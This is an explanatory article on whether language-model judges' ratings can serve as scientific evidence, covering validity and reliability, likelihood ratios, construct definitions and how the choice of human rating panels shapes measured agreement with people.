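# Can machine judgements count as scientific evidence? Language models as judges compared with human raters

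## Language models as judges, and what it means to measure something

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer whatever text a user gives it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known product of this kind. Such programs first drew attention for what they could write, but researchers soon began using them to judge text too. A model can score an essay, sort newspaper articles by topic, choose the better of two summaries or mark a tweet as hostile, and it can do this many thousands of times for little money. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge".

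Researchers now use these verdicts as scientific data. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and 2025. It found 27, none from 2022, in which researchers had prompted a language model to assign a number or category to a social concept. They most often used these ratings in the paper's main analysis. Although 27 is a small number, it means that a theory about politics or the mind can now rest on ratings that no person gave, and it is fair to ask what justifies trusting them.

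### What a judge is

A judge is a language model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings that rates, labels or compares items. The prompt holds the item itself, a criterion, and an instruction about the form of the answer. The criterion may be a single word, such as "clear", or a rubric, which is a written guide to what each score requires. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, put this into a formula:

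E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item, C is everything else in the prompt, and ⊕ joins the two into one text. P_LLM is the model, which builds its reply piece by piece according to probabilities, and E is the resulting score, label or choice. The same prompt can therefore produce different verdicts on different runs, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Because C is part of the formula, rewording the instructions creates a different judge, even if the model is the same.

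Suppose a researcher wants to know how clearly some short texts explain the tides. The prompt could take any of these forms:

| Format | Instruction to the model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one item | "Read the explanation. How clear is it to a reader with no scientific training? Answer with a whole number from 1 (very unclear) to 5 (very clear)." | 4 |
| Comparing two items | "Read explanations A and B. Which is clearer to a reader with no scientific training? Answer A, B or tie." | B |
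| Checking a list of criteria | "Read the explanation. Answer yes or no to each statement. (1) It explains every technical term. (2) It names the cause before the effect. (3) It gives an everyday example." | yes, no, yes |

Explanation A could receive all three replies without contradiction: that it is fairly clear, that B is clearer, and that it meets two of three criteria.

Scoring needs only one request per text and puts every text on the same scale, but the prompt above doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4. Comparing texts in pairs avoids that problem, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, since n texts make n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten texts and 4,950 for a hundred. With a checklist, the researcher rather than the model decides what clarity consists of, but a text can meet every item and still be unclear. Some judges also receive a correct answer to compare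 with. When GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, graded answers to mathematics questions, it passed wrong ones in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had first worked out separately.

A program then has to turn the model's reply into a number, which can be difficult because the model may answer with a paragraph or refuse. Only four of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues examined described this step. If refusals cluster on sensitive subjects and the researcher drops those texts, the remaining texts no longer represent the collection.

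### How the practice began

Before 2023, a researcher with ten thousand texts to rate could use trained people, who were slow and expensive, or automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference answer. These measures were fast but missed anything beyond the wording.

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, March 2023) compared ChatGPT with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The study used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate what users post. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, what its topic was and what stance it took. Trained research assistants had already labelled the texts, and ChatGPT and the crowd-workers got the same written instructions. Measured against the assistants' labels,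 ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd-workers' on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, roughly a thirtieth of the crowd-workers' price.

That study measured accuracy as agreement with the research assistants, counting only texts on which two assistants had agreed with each other. This excluded the hardest texts. The model could not have beaten the assistants on this measure, because their labels defined the right answer. The study showed that ChatGPT's labels matched those of trained annotators more often than Mechanical Turk workers' labels did.

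Three months later Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its name. They wanted to rank chatbots by the quality of their open-ended answers. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, say which of two answers was better. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 and a human rater agreed 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed 81% of the time. The 85% leaves out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With those included, agreement was much lower, at 66% and 63%, though the comparison between machine and human was similar. Many readers took the higher figures to mean that the machine was as good as a person.

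*GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) describes two early objections. One researcher warned that ChatGPT labelled the same material inconsistently, and another group found that its performance depended so much on the dataset and task that they wanted it checked against human labels for each new one. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) later traced enthusiasm for model judges to four assumptions: that models can act as proxies for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. The last two are reasons to want a model as a judge, but they have no bearing on whether its judgements are right.

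### Reliability and validity on a bathroom scale

Clarity is a construct, a property that the ratings are supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses socioeconomic status as an example. Researchers have to infer it from things such as income, education and occupation, and each inference rests on an assumption that may be false. Body weight is simpler, so it is a good example for learning the vocabulary.

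A man who weighs 70 kg steps five times on a bathroom scale that reads about 3 kg too high, and sees 73.1, 72.9, 73.0, 73.2 and 72.8. The scale has high reliability, meaning that its readings are largely free of random variation. (When a single judge rates the same item repeatedly, the narrower term is repeatability.) Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a number as a measurement of the construct, which here is the man's weight. The evidence doesn't support reading 73 as his weight, because the scale adds about 3 kg every time.

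The man can't discover this error by weighing himself again. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as the true value plus an error, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, averaging many measurements removes them. The scale's errors scatter around 3 kg, so his readings average 73 kg whether he takes five or a thousand. To detect the error, he needs an outside reference, such as a certified 20 kg weight, which the scale will show as 23 kg. In research with judges, the equivalent is a reference label, the human or otherwise established answer against which the researcher checks a verdict.

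Whether the 3 kg error matters depends on what he wants to know. If he loses 2 kg, the scale will still show a loss of 2 kg, and it will still rank his family correctly by weight. The error matters only when he needs his actual weight, for example to check whether he is under a limit of 72 kg. Validity is therefore a property of a particular interpretation of the numbers, not of the scale itself. Even an accurate scale measures only weight, so its readings would not be a valid measure of his fitness. Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous than a constant error. Jacobs and Wallach mention research on dating websites where both sexes overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more, so the reported heights exaggerate the difference between the sexes. Similarly, a judge that adds half a point to every text does not affect a comparison between two groups of texts.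 If it adds half a point only to long texts, and one group writes longer texts, it creates a false difference between the groups.

A language model's judgements can be far more reliable than they are valid. In a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues, two runs of ChatGPT at a low temperature setting gave the same label 97% of the time on average. Its accuracy in deciding whether a text was relevant ranged from 59% on one set of texts to 83% on another.

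Clarity and ideology have no reference standard of the kind that exists for weight. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels on which everybody agrees. Researchers mostly fall back on human ratings, which contain errors of their own. A language model judge and a panel of human raters may agree because both mistake a confident tone for a clear explanation, so agreement with people is only one of several kinds of evidence for validity.

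### Four statistical terms

Researchers usually use statistical tests to relate ratings to a theory. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if researchers repeated a sound study many times. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from the tested hypothesis's prediction as the observed data, if that hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) and every other assumption of the analysis were true. A false positive is a finding that something is present when it is absent, such as hostility in a harmless tweet or an effect in a study. A false negative is a finding that something is absent when it is present.

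If a judge matches the reference label on 80 of 100 tweets, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. Even experienced people misread confidence intervals and p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and teachers of statistics, and found errors in every group. A common error is to read the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true.

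With machine ratings, the words "every other assumption" in the definition of the p-value deserve the most attention. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a small p-value indicates a problem somewhere in the set of assumptions but doesn't show where. One of those assumptions is normally that the measurements are sound. Cheap labels make this problem worse because they make large samples easy to collect. If the man on the scale weighed himself ten thousand times, with readings that scatter by 0.2 kg, his confidence interval would run from 72.996 to 73.004 kg, and the estimate would still be 3 kg off.

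### Three uses of a model's verdict

A prompt might ask a model whether a social media post is offensive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A researcher may use the answer to learn about the post, the people who would read it, or the model. The prompt and reply can be identical in all three cases, but each kind of conclusion requires different evidence.

Most published work treats the judge as an instrument that measures texts. Of the 50 measurement tasks that Desai and colleagues found, 47 were of this kind. For example, Gilardi and colleagues studied tweets by having ChatGPT label them as for, against or neutral about repealing Section 230, an American law on the liability of internet platforms. This use requires a definition of the construct, reference labels on the same sort of text, and evidence that the judge reproduces those labels well enough. The model does not need to resemble a person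 in any other way.

The remaining three tasks used the model's answers in place of human participants' answers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) treats these "virtual subjects" as a separate role for a model. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which is critical of the idea, the usual prompt describes a person or group (American women over 40, say), presents a stimulus such as a short story, and adds the questionnaire. These tasks have no correct answer for a reference label to record, so what matters is whether the model's answers match what those people would have said, including how much they would have differed among themselves. If half the population finds a post offensive, a model that answers "yes" a hundred times is highly repeatable but simulates that population badly.

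A model that stands in for human participants must also show no effect where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by Cui and colleagues that covered 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people, so the first figure is misleading on its own. If 50 effects were significant in human samples and 50 were not, a simulation at those upper limits, which need not come from the same model, would return about 40 significant results from the first group and about 41 from the second. A significant result would then be almost useless for predicting whether the effect was significant in people. Some of the human null results may be false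 negatives, in which case the models would be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest.

Finally, researchers can measure the model's own behaviour. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes language models as objects of inquiry for social science as well as tools. In an early example, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of two answers affects the verdict. They generated pairs of similar answers to the same question and asked for a verdict on each pair before and after swapping the order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. When the researchers changed the names attached to the answers, that figure dropped to 11%, so much of the apparent preference for first place was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

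That result neither uses nor requires human ratings. It depends on changing one thing at a time, testing enough pairs, and recording the exact model and prompt. It holds only for that model and prompt. People also sometimes favour an option because of its position in a list, but only experiments with people can show that.

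## Stating the claim and what the ratings are supposed to measure

Several steps separate a model's rating from a theory about people, and each adds an assumption. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), a study of American politics on Facebook, is a good example. It looked at which posts drew the most reactions before and after each main party went through a crisis in July 2024. A gunman shot Donald Trump on the 13th, and Joe Biden gave up his campaign for re-election on the 21st.

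### From a theory to a number

The researchers started from social identity theory, which holds that merely sorting people into groups can make them favour their own group and dislike the other. Some psychologists add that when a group is under threat, warmth towards one's own side should matter more than hostility to the other. This leads to the testable hypothesis that after a crisis in a party, posts expressing solidarity with it should gain engagement, meaning likes, shares and other reactions. To test this, the researchers collected 62,118 posts from 484 partisan accounts and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each for "ingroup solidarity".

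| Step | In this study | Assumption that the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A threat to a group strengthens attachment to one's own side | None: this is the claim under test |
| Hypothesis | After a party's crisis, solidarity posts from its side gain engagement | Reactions on Facebook reflect attachment to the party |
| Construct | Ingroup solidarity | Solidarity is one property, distinct from excitement or relief |
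| Definition | Praise for the party, pride in allies and talk of unity count, but attacks on opponents don't | The definition covers solidarity and nothing else |
| Prompt | The definition, then a request for "yes" or "no" | GPT-4o applies the definition as written |
| Score | 1 or 0 for each post | Errors don't depend on the party or the week |
| Estimate | How much more engagement solidarity posts get than other posts, in each period | The statistical model separates solidarity from everything else that changed |

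The results fit the hypothesis. On liberal accounts, solidarity posts drew 20% more engagement than other posts before the two crises and 91% more after Biden withdrew. On conservative accounts, they drew 36% more before the shooting, 53% more after it and 26% more after Biden's withdrawal.

Two people also labelled 3,000 of the posts, and GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.79 for solidarity when measured against their labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge finds most of the posts it should find and raises few false alarms. The score is decent support for the prompt step but weaker support for the score step. After Biden withdrew, Democrats rallied behind Kamala Harris. If GPT-4o labelled almost any post about her as solidarity, the 91% might reflect interest in the biggest news of the week. A single F1 score can't exclude this, because the errors might cluster in that week. Only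 6.5% of the liberal posts, about 2,140, carried the solidarity label, so a few hundred wrong labels could affect the result.

### When a surprising result counts against the judge

The psychologist Paul Meehl worked out the logic of this problem long before language models existed. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, wrote the test of a theory like this:

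(T · A₁ · A₂ · Cp · Cn) → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

The dots mean "and". T is the theory, and A₁ and A₂ are auxiliary theories, some of them about the measuring instruments. Cp is the assumption that other things are equal, and Cn is the assumption that the researchers did what they reported. Together these imply that if O₁ happens, O₂ will too. If O₁ happens and O₂ doesn't, we can conclude only that at least one statement on the left is false, and it may or may not be T.

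Meehl's example is a study of whether introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The experimenter tells students that they failed an exam, then scores the stories they make up about pictures for signs of wanting company. The test assumes that the bad news makes students anxious and that the stories reveal their need for company. Meehl thought both assumptions were arguably as doubtful as the theory itself. The assumption that GPT-4o's yes labels pick out solidarity is of the same kind, and the table above lists six such assumptions. If a researcher is 90% sure of each, and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

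A prediction can also succeed for the wrong reason. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a case from Rodrigues's own research. Teams of three AI agents (language models working together on a task) planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. According to a judge, the rate of false statements rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when every agent could read the others' messages. Rodrigues took this to mean that the agents were passing errors to one another.

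However, the judge was prompted to flag any statement incompatible with the facts. If the planning agent wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge counted this as an error, even though the agent was pointing one out. Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel the saved messages, separating errors that an agent asserted from errors that it attributed to someone else. The rate still rose, by 0.200, when Rodrigues counted every mention, but it changed by −0.021 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004) when only assertions were counted. Of 50 messages from the other two agents, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew the claim.

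People have not yet checked the new labels. Some later trials also showed a small rise in asserted errors, so agents may sometimes adopt a teammate's mistake. Still, the original measurement was clearly flawed, because the ratings were supposed to measure false assertion but the prompt asked about contradiction. A better model would not have helped, since all three models together reproduced the original effect when Rodrigues counted mentions. The flaw also biased the comparison, because agents that read each other's messages have more errors to report, and the judge's mistakes were therefore concentrated among those agents.

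### How much a verdict is worth

Suppose a judge compares two explanations of the tides and prefers A. Perhaps A is clearer. Perhaps it is no clearer, merely longer, and the judge has a weakness for long texts. The verdict favours the first hypothesis only if it was more probable under the first than under the second. Philosophers call this the law of likelihood, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* the measure of how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis is a ratio:

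likelihood ratio = P(judge prefers A, if A is clearer) / P(judge prefers A, if A is merely longer)

If the judge picks A with probability 0.9 when A is clearer and 0.6 when A is merely longer, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the probability when A is merely longer is 0.1 instead, the ratio is 9. A reader who sees the judge pick A updates a belief by multiplying its odds by the ratio. If the two hypotheses are the only possibilities, a reader who thought them equally likely would now give "clearer" a probability of 60% in the first case and 90% in the second. A reader who started at 20% would end at 27% or 69%.

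The judge prefers a clearer text equally often in both cases, yet its verdict is strong evidence in one and weak evidence in the other. How often the judge prefers a clearer text doesn't by itself determine the strength of the evidence. A judge that nearly always answers "tie", but prefers A 9% of the time when A is clearer and 1% when A is merely longer, also gives a ratio of 9.

Many weak verdicts can add up to strong evidence only if the errors are independent from pair to pair and the figure of 0.6 is right. In that case, if one writer's texts are always the longer ones and the judge prefers them in all ten pairs, the ten ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58. But if the judge actually prefers the longer text 90% of the time whether or not it is clearer, every ratio is 1, and no number of verdicts would change the odds.

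To find the second probability, researchers have to change a text in a way that shouldn't matter and check whether the judge's verdict changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this and also made changes that should matter. Their construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style, while others changed its substance, for example from "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins. People, not models, decided which edits made a claim go further. At a comparable setting, seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the substantive ones.

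Going by these averages, a judge changes its verdict with a probability of roughly 0.319 when the substance of a claim changes and 0.055 when only the style does. The ratio is about 5.8, which makes a changed verdict respectable evidence that the substance changed. An unchanged verdict is much weaker evidence that only the style changed, because its probability is 0.945 in that case and still 0.681 when the substance changes, a ratio of about 1.4. A researcher therefore learns very little when such a judge finds no difference between two claims. The judges were also about 12 percentage points worse at noticing that a claim had become more emphatic than at noticing that it had come to cover more cases.

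Not everybody accepts likelihood ratios as the measure of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classical school of statistics rejects the law of likelihood, and that the law's strictest defenders apply it only to hypotheses that fix exact probabilities. The hypothesis "A is merely longer" doesn't fix one until somebody has measured how often the judge favours longer text. The philosopher Ian Hacking, after whom the law is often named, later objected that a given ratio doesn't represent the same amount of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts the objection but argues that the ratio can be calibrated. The dispute changes little for someone using a judge, because a classical significance test also requires the probability of the result when the effect is absent. Either way, the researcher has to know how often the judge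 would prefer A for the wrong reason.

### Seven kinds of evidence for validity

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and distinguish seven kinds of evidence for it. Here they are, with examples of how each might apply to the solidarity labels.

| Kind | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Read a hundred posts labelled "yes" |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | See whether the judge finds quiet thanks to volunteers as well as loud praise for leaders |
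| Convergent | Do the scores match other, well-validated measures of the same construct? | Compare them with trained coders' labels |
| Discriminant | Do the scores pick up some other construct? | See whether the judge says "yes" to cheerful posts about football |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related things that are not part of the measure? | See whether accounts with more solidarity posts also raise more money for the party |
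| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out theoretical expectations about the construct? | See whether solidarity rises after a terror attack, as earlier research would suggest |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Ask whether politicians would write for the judge if a platform promoted "solidarity" posts |

Correlation with human ratings belongs only in the third row, and it counts there only if those ratings are themselves valid. In the hypothesis row, Marks and colleagues can't use the surge after Biden's withdrawal as evidence both that the labels work and that the theory is right.

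Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably correlate well with those of any other program that uses arrests, and the correlation would hide the problem they share. In another example, American health programmes used the cost of a patient's care to measure the patient's need for care. Discriminant and predictive checks exposed the mistake by showing that only 18% of the patients whom one model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar costs were not similarly healthy. Costs reflected Black patients' needs differently, partly because these patients had less access to care.

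Human ratings of text may have a similar flaw. Chen and colleagues gave simple predictors only surface features of two chatbot answers, such as their length. The predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers. A judge could therefore reach that level of agreement without assessing quality. This doesn't prove that people voted for length, since longer answers may often be better.

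In practice researchers rely mostly on convergent validation. For 39 of the 50 measurement tasks that Desai and colleagues reviewed, the researchers compared the model's ratings with another measurement of the same concept, usually human labels but sometimes the output of other software, which they often hadn't validated either. They reported no validation for 8 tasks and only one kind for 28 of the other 42. One comparison used 50 posts out of 68,000. If the construct were solidarity and 6.5% of posts expressed it, a sample of that size would contain about three examples.

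The same review found that for 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept without defining it, as in a prompt that asked whether a post was "offensive". Only four tasks had a detailed definition saying what counts and what doesn't, and the solidarity prompt was one of them. One study found that adding such a definition to a prompt sometimes made models less accurate. Desai and colleagues therefore see validation as the main reason to write one. Without a definition, nobody can check whether the ratings leave out part of the concept, and the model's interpretation ends up determining what the concept means.

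### When the human ratings are in doubt too

Early studies justified model judges by their correlation with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this works only if the human ratings measure what researchers say they do. A review of twenty years of human evaluation in language technology found vague instructions, and criteria that researchers had defined inconsistently or not at all. Even when a judge's scores correlate with such ratings, it is hard to say what those scores measure.

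Their main example is SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings for fluency and three other qualities. Researchers often use it to test judges. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the original instructions for fluency with the prompts in three later papers:

| Where | What "fluency" meant | Scale | How raters or judges saw the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human raters | Individual sentences are well written and grammatical | 1–5 | Five at once |
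| First paper | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | 1–3 | One at a time |
| Second paper | The original definition, with "disfluency" as the lowest grade | 1–5 and 1–100 | One at a time |
| Third paper | No definition, but fluency "relative to the passage" | A or B, or 1–10 | In pairs, or one at a time |

"Disfluency" usually refers to interruptions in speech, such as stammering. "Relative to the passage" is also odd, because whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't depend on the article it summarises. All three papers could report a correlation with human fluency ratings, but their judges were given different questions, none exactly the one put to the human raters. SummEval's panels of raters disagreed too, and in other research the choice of prompt has determined whether a result was statistically significant.

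Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that models often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and that they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Asking the judge to explain its verdict adds face validity at most, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model arrived at the score.

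Model judges can still be defended, because most of these faults began with people. The vague criteria and missing definitions come from decades of human evaluation. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, adds that human coders change their standards as they learn, lose concentration and burn out. Averaging their ratings doesn't remove errors that lean one way. Hansen also cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd-workers use language models for their tasks. If so, agreement between a judge and the crowd may partly be agreement between two models.

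Researchers can publish a model judge's instructions in full and run them again, whereas much of the instruction given to human coders happens in training sessions and conversations that nobody records. Chehbouni and colleagues could criticise the fluency prompts line by line because the prompts were in print. But across the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues reviewed, researchers reported the prompt for 45 and the settings that control randomness for only 26. They also often named a commercial product without saying which version they had used, so nobody can rerun the same judge.

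Desai and colleagues argue that an undefined concept is a bigger problem when a model does the rating than when people do. Coders from one discipline may share an understanding of "extremism" from their training, or reach one in meetings, and a sample of ordinary people at least represents some group's understanding. A model's interpretation comes from an unknown mixture of texts, so even a complete record that includes the prompt doesn't show which meaning of "extremism" the model's ratings reflect.

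Hansen proposes a test that needs no human ratings. A model labels a text, and a model then writes new texts from the label alone or with a few details such as style and length. If the new texts resemble the original closely enough, the label passes. Hansen adds two checks to guard against circular reasoning. The judge must recover the label from the new texts, and different labels must produce clearly different texts. Hansen concedes that the method would miss errors that cancel out, as when the judge swaps positive and negative and the writing model swaps them back, but considers this highly unlikely. A misunderstanding shared by the judge and the writing model seems a more serious risk. If both confuse a confident tone with clarity, the judge will label a confident text as clear, the writing model will produce another confident text when asked for a clear one, and the label will pass.

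Only somebody who knows what the researcher means by clarity can catch that mistake. Desai and colleagues recommend that researchers who plan to use a model label some of the texts by hand themselves, discuss the cases they disagree on, and revise the definition until it settles those cases.

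## Collecting the human ratings used for comparison

Once researchers have a definition, they need other people to apply it so that they can compare the judge's ratings with human ones. They must choose who rates the texts, how many people rate each one, what instructions the raters get and whether they may confer. They must also decide whether to keep the raters' disagreements or average their ratings. Each choice can change the judge's measured agreement with people, even when the judge's ratings stay the same.

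### Who rates, and under what rules

Crowd-workers produce ratings quickly. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes a project that collected 7,000 from them in one day. It also cites a review that found only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described any quality control.

The choice of rater can greatly affect the accuracy and consistency of human ratings. *LongEval* (2023) tested whether people could spot errors that researchers had planted in summaries. On this yes-or-no task, Mechanical Turk workers with good records were right 62% of the time, and freelancers with professional writing experience 90% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.15 among the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.71 among the freelancers.

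The researchers could score that test because they had planted the errors themselves. Clarity ratings can't be checked against known correct answers. Even if a panel of oceanographers agreed perfectly about which explanation of the tides is clearest to lay readers, lay readers themselves might find a different one clearer.

Raters can work alone or confer. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on securing AI systems that retrieve documents, 32 annotators first had to score 95% on a practice test. Two of them then coded each study, and a third person resolved any disagreements. The survey reports 89.8% agreement between the two annotators before the third person stepped in. Agreement can't be meaningfully measured after that point because only one answer remains.

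Three master's students rated summaries of product reviews on a five-point scale for *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024). They discussed and re-rated every case in which two scores differed by at least 2 points. Discussion can correct mistakes, such as when one rater has overlooked a factual error, but a rater may also give way to a more confident colleague. Only the ratings from before the discussion show how far raters agree independently, so researchers should save them.

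### One judge and two panels

Two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowd-workers, rated the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, the collection with the disputed fluency ratings. Sixteen computer programs had written the summaries for 100 news articles. Both panels got the same instructions and scored coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. *SummEval* (2020) averaged each panel's scores and found a correlation of about zero between the two sets of averages. *HaRiM+* (2022) also found them unrelated, and relied on the experts' ratings.

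Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, worked out what this means for a model judge. The main judge was the largest of six models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Narayanan didn't ask it to write out a score, but read off the probability that it gave to each digit from 1 to 5 and took the weighted average. A judge that puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, for example, gets a score of 4.4. These are the correlations over all 1,600 summaries:

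| Criterion | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowd-worker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A researcher could truthfully report that this judge correlates 0.55 with human raters on average, or that it correlates 0.04 with them.

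The crowd-workers weren't clicking at random, because they could predict one another's scores, and on relevance they did so slightly better than the experts did. A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either, because the experts' average scores predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. Across the six models, whose sizes differ by a factor of 64, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with some dips, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

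Narayanan also tested for a halo effect, in which raters who like a summary give it high marks for everything. If that had happened, the crowd's scores should have followed the experts' overall opinion of each summary, but the correlation was only 0.07. The crowd-workers weren't rewarding length either, since its correlation with their scores was between −0.01 and 0.09.

An analysis of variance gives a better idea of what the panels were doing. η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in scores that a grouping accounts for. Grouping by program would give an η² of 1 if each program always got the same score and scores differed between programs, and 0 if all programs had the same average. Even a meaningless grouping accounts for a little variation by chance, so Narayanan shuffled the data 2,000 times to see how much.

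| Scores from | η² by program (0.009 expected by luck) | η² by article (0.062 expected by luck) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowd-workers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |

SummEval is meant for comparing summarising programs, but the crowd-workers' scores contain no detectable information about which program is better. Narayanan concludes that the crowd-workers responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, but that can only be a small part of the explanation. Differences between articles account for at most 16% of the variation in the crowd's average scores, while the reliability of those averages, about 0.83, implies that about 83% of the variation isn't noise. Most of what the crowd-workers agreed about must therefore concern individual summaries, and nobody knows what it was.

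The study covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. Narayanan reworded the criteria in the prompt instead of copying the raters' instructions. The two panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's earlier scores in the second, when their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd-workers rated once, anonymously. The gap might come from the people, the procedure or both, and Narayanan warns against treating it as proof that crowd-workers do poor work. The crowd-workers in this study had passed a screening and earned $12 an hour on average.

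The test is hard to repeat elsewhere. Narayanan checked 13 collections that researchers use to validate judges, and only SummEval had two identifiable panels, enough ratings per item and several programs to compare. However, research on machine translation found a similar pattern in 2021. Professional translators and crowd-workers ranked translation systems quite differently, and some automatic measures followed the professionals more closely.

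### The agreement ceiling

A judge's correlation with a panel also depends on how noisy the panel's average is. Suppose that every rating of a text is t + e. Here t is the average score that a very large number of similar raters would give the text, and e is one rater's deviation from it. Let V be the variance of t across the texts and N the variance of the deviations. The reliability of a single rater is the share of the variance that isn't noise:

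R₁ = V / (V + N)

If k raters work independently, their deviations partly cancel, and the noise in their average has variance N/k. Substituting this gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

R_k = V / (V + N/k) = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

Now imagine a perfect judge that gives every text exactly the score t. The noise is unrelated to t, so the covariance between this judge's scores and the panel's average is just V. To get the correlation, we divide by both standard deviations:

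V / √(V × (V + N/k)) = √R_k

This is the agreement ceiling. For relevance, Narayanan estimated the reliability of one SummEval expert at 0.453. Three experts have a reliability of (3 × 0.453) / (1 + 2 × 0.453) = 1.359/1.906 = 0.713, and the square root is 0.844, or 0.845 without the intermediate rounding. With other numbers of equally reliable experts, the formula gives:

| Experts per summary | Reliability of their average | Agreement ceiling |
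|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.453 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.805 | 0.897 |
| 10 | 0.892 | 0.945 |

The judge's correlation of 0.594 with the three experts on relevance is therefore about 70% of the possible maximum. Its expected correlation with a single expert is only about 0.47. Wong and Paritosh (2022) point out in *k-Rater Reliability* that researchers who use averaged ratings often report the reliability of a single rater, which makes their data look less reliable than they are.

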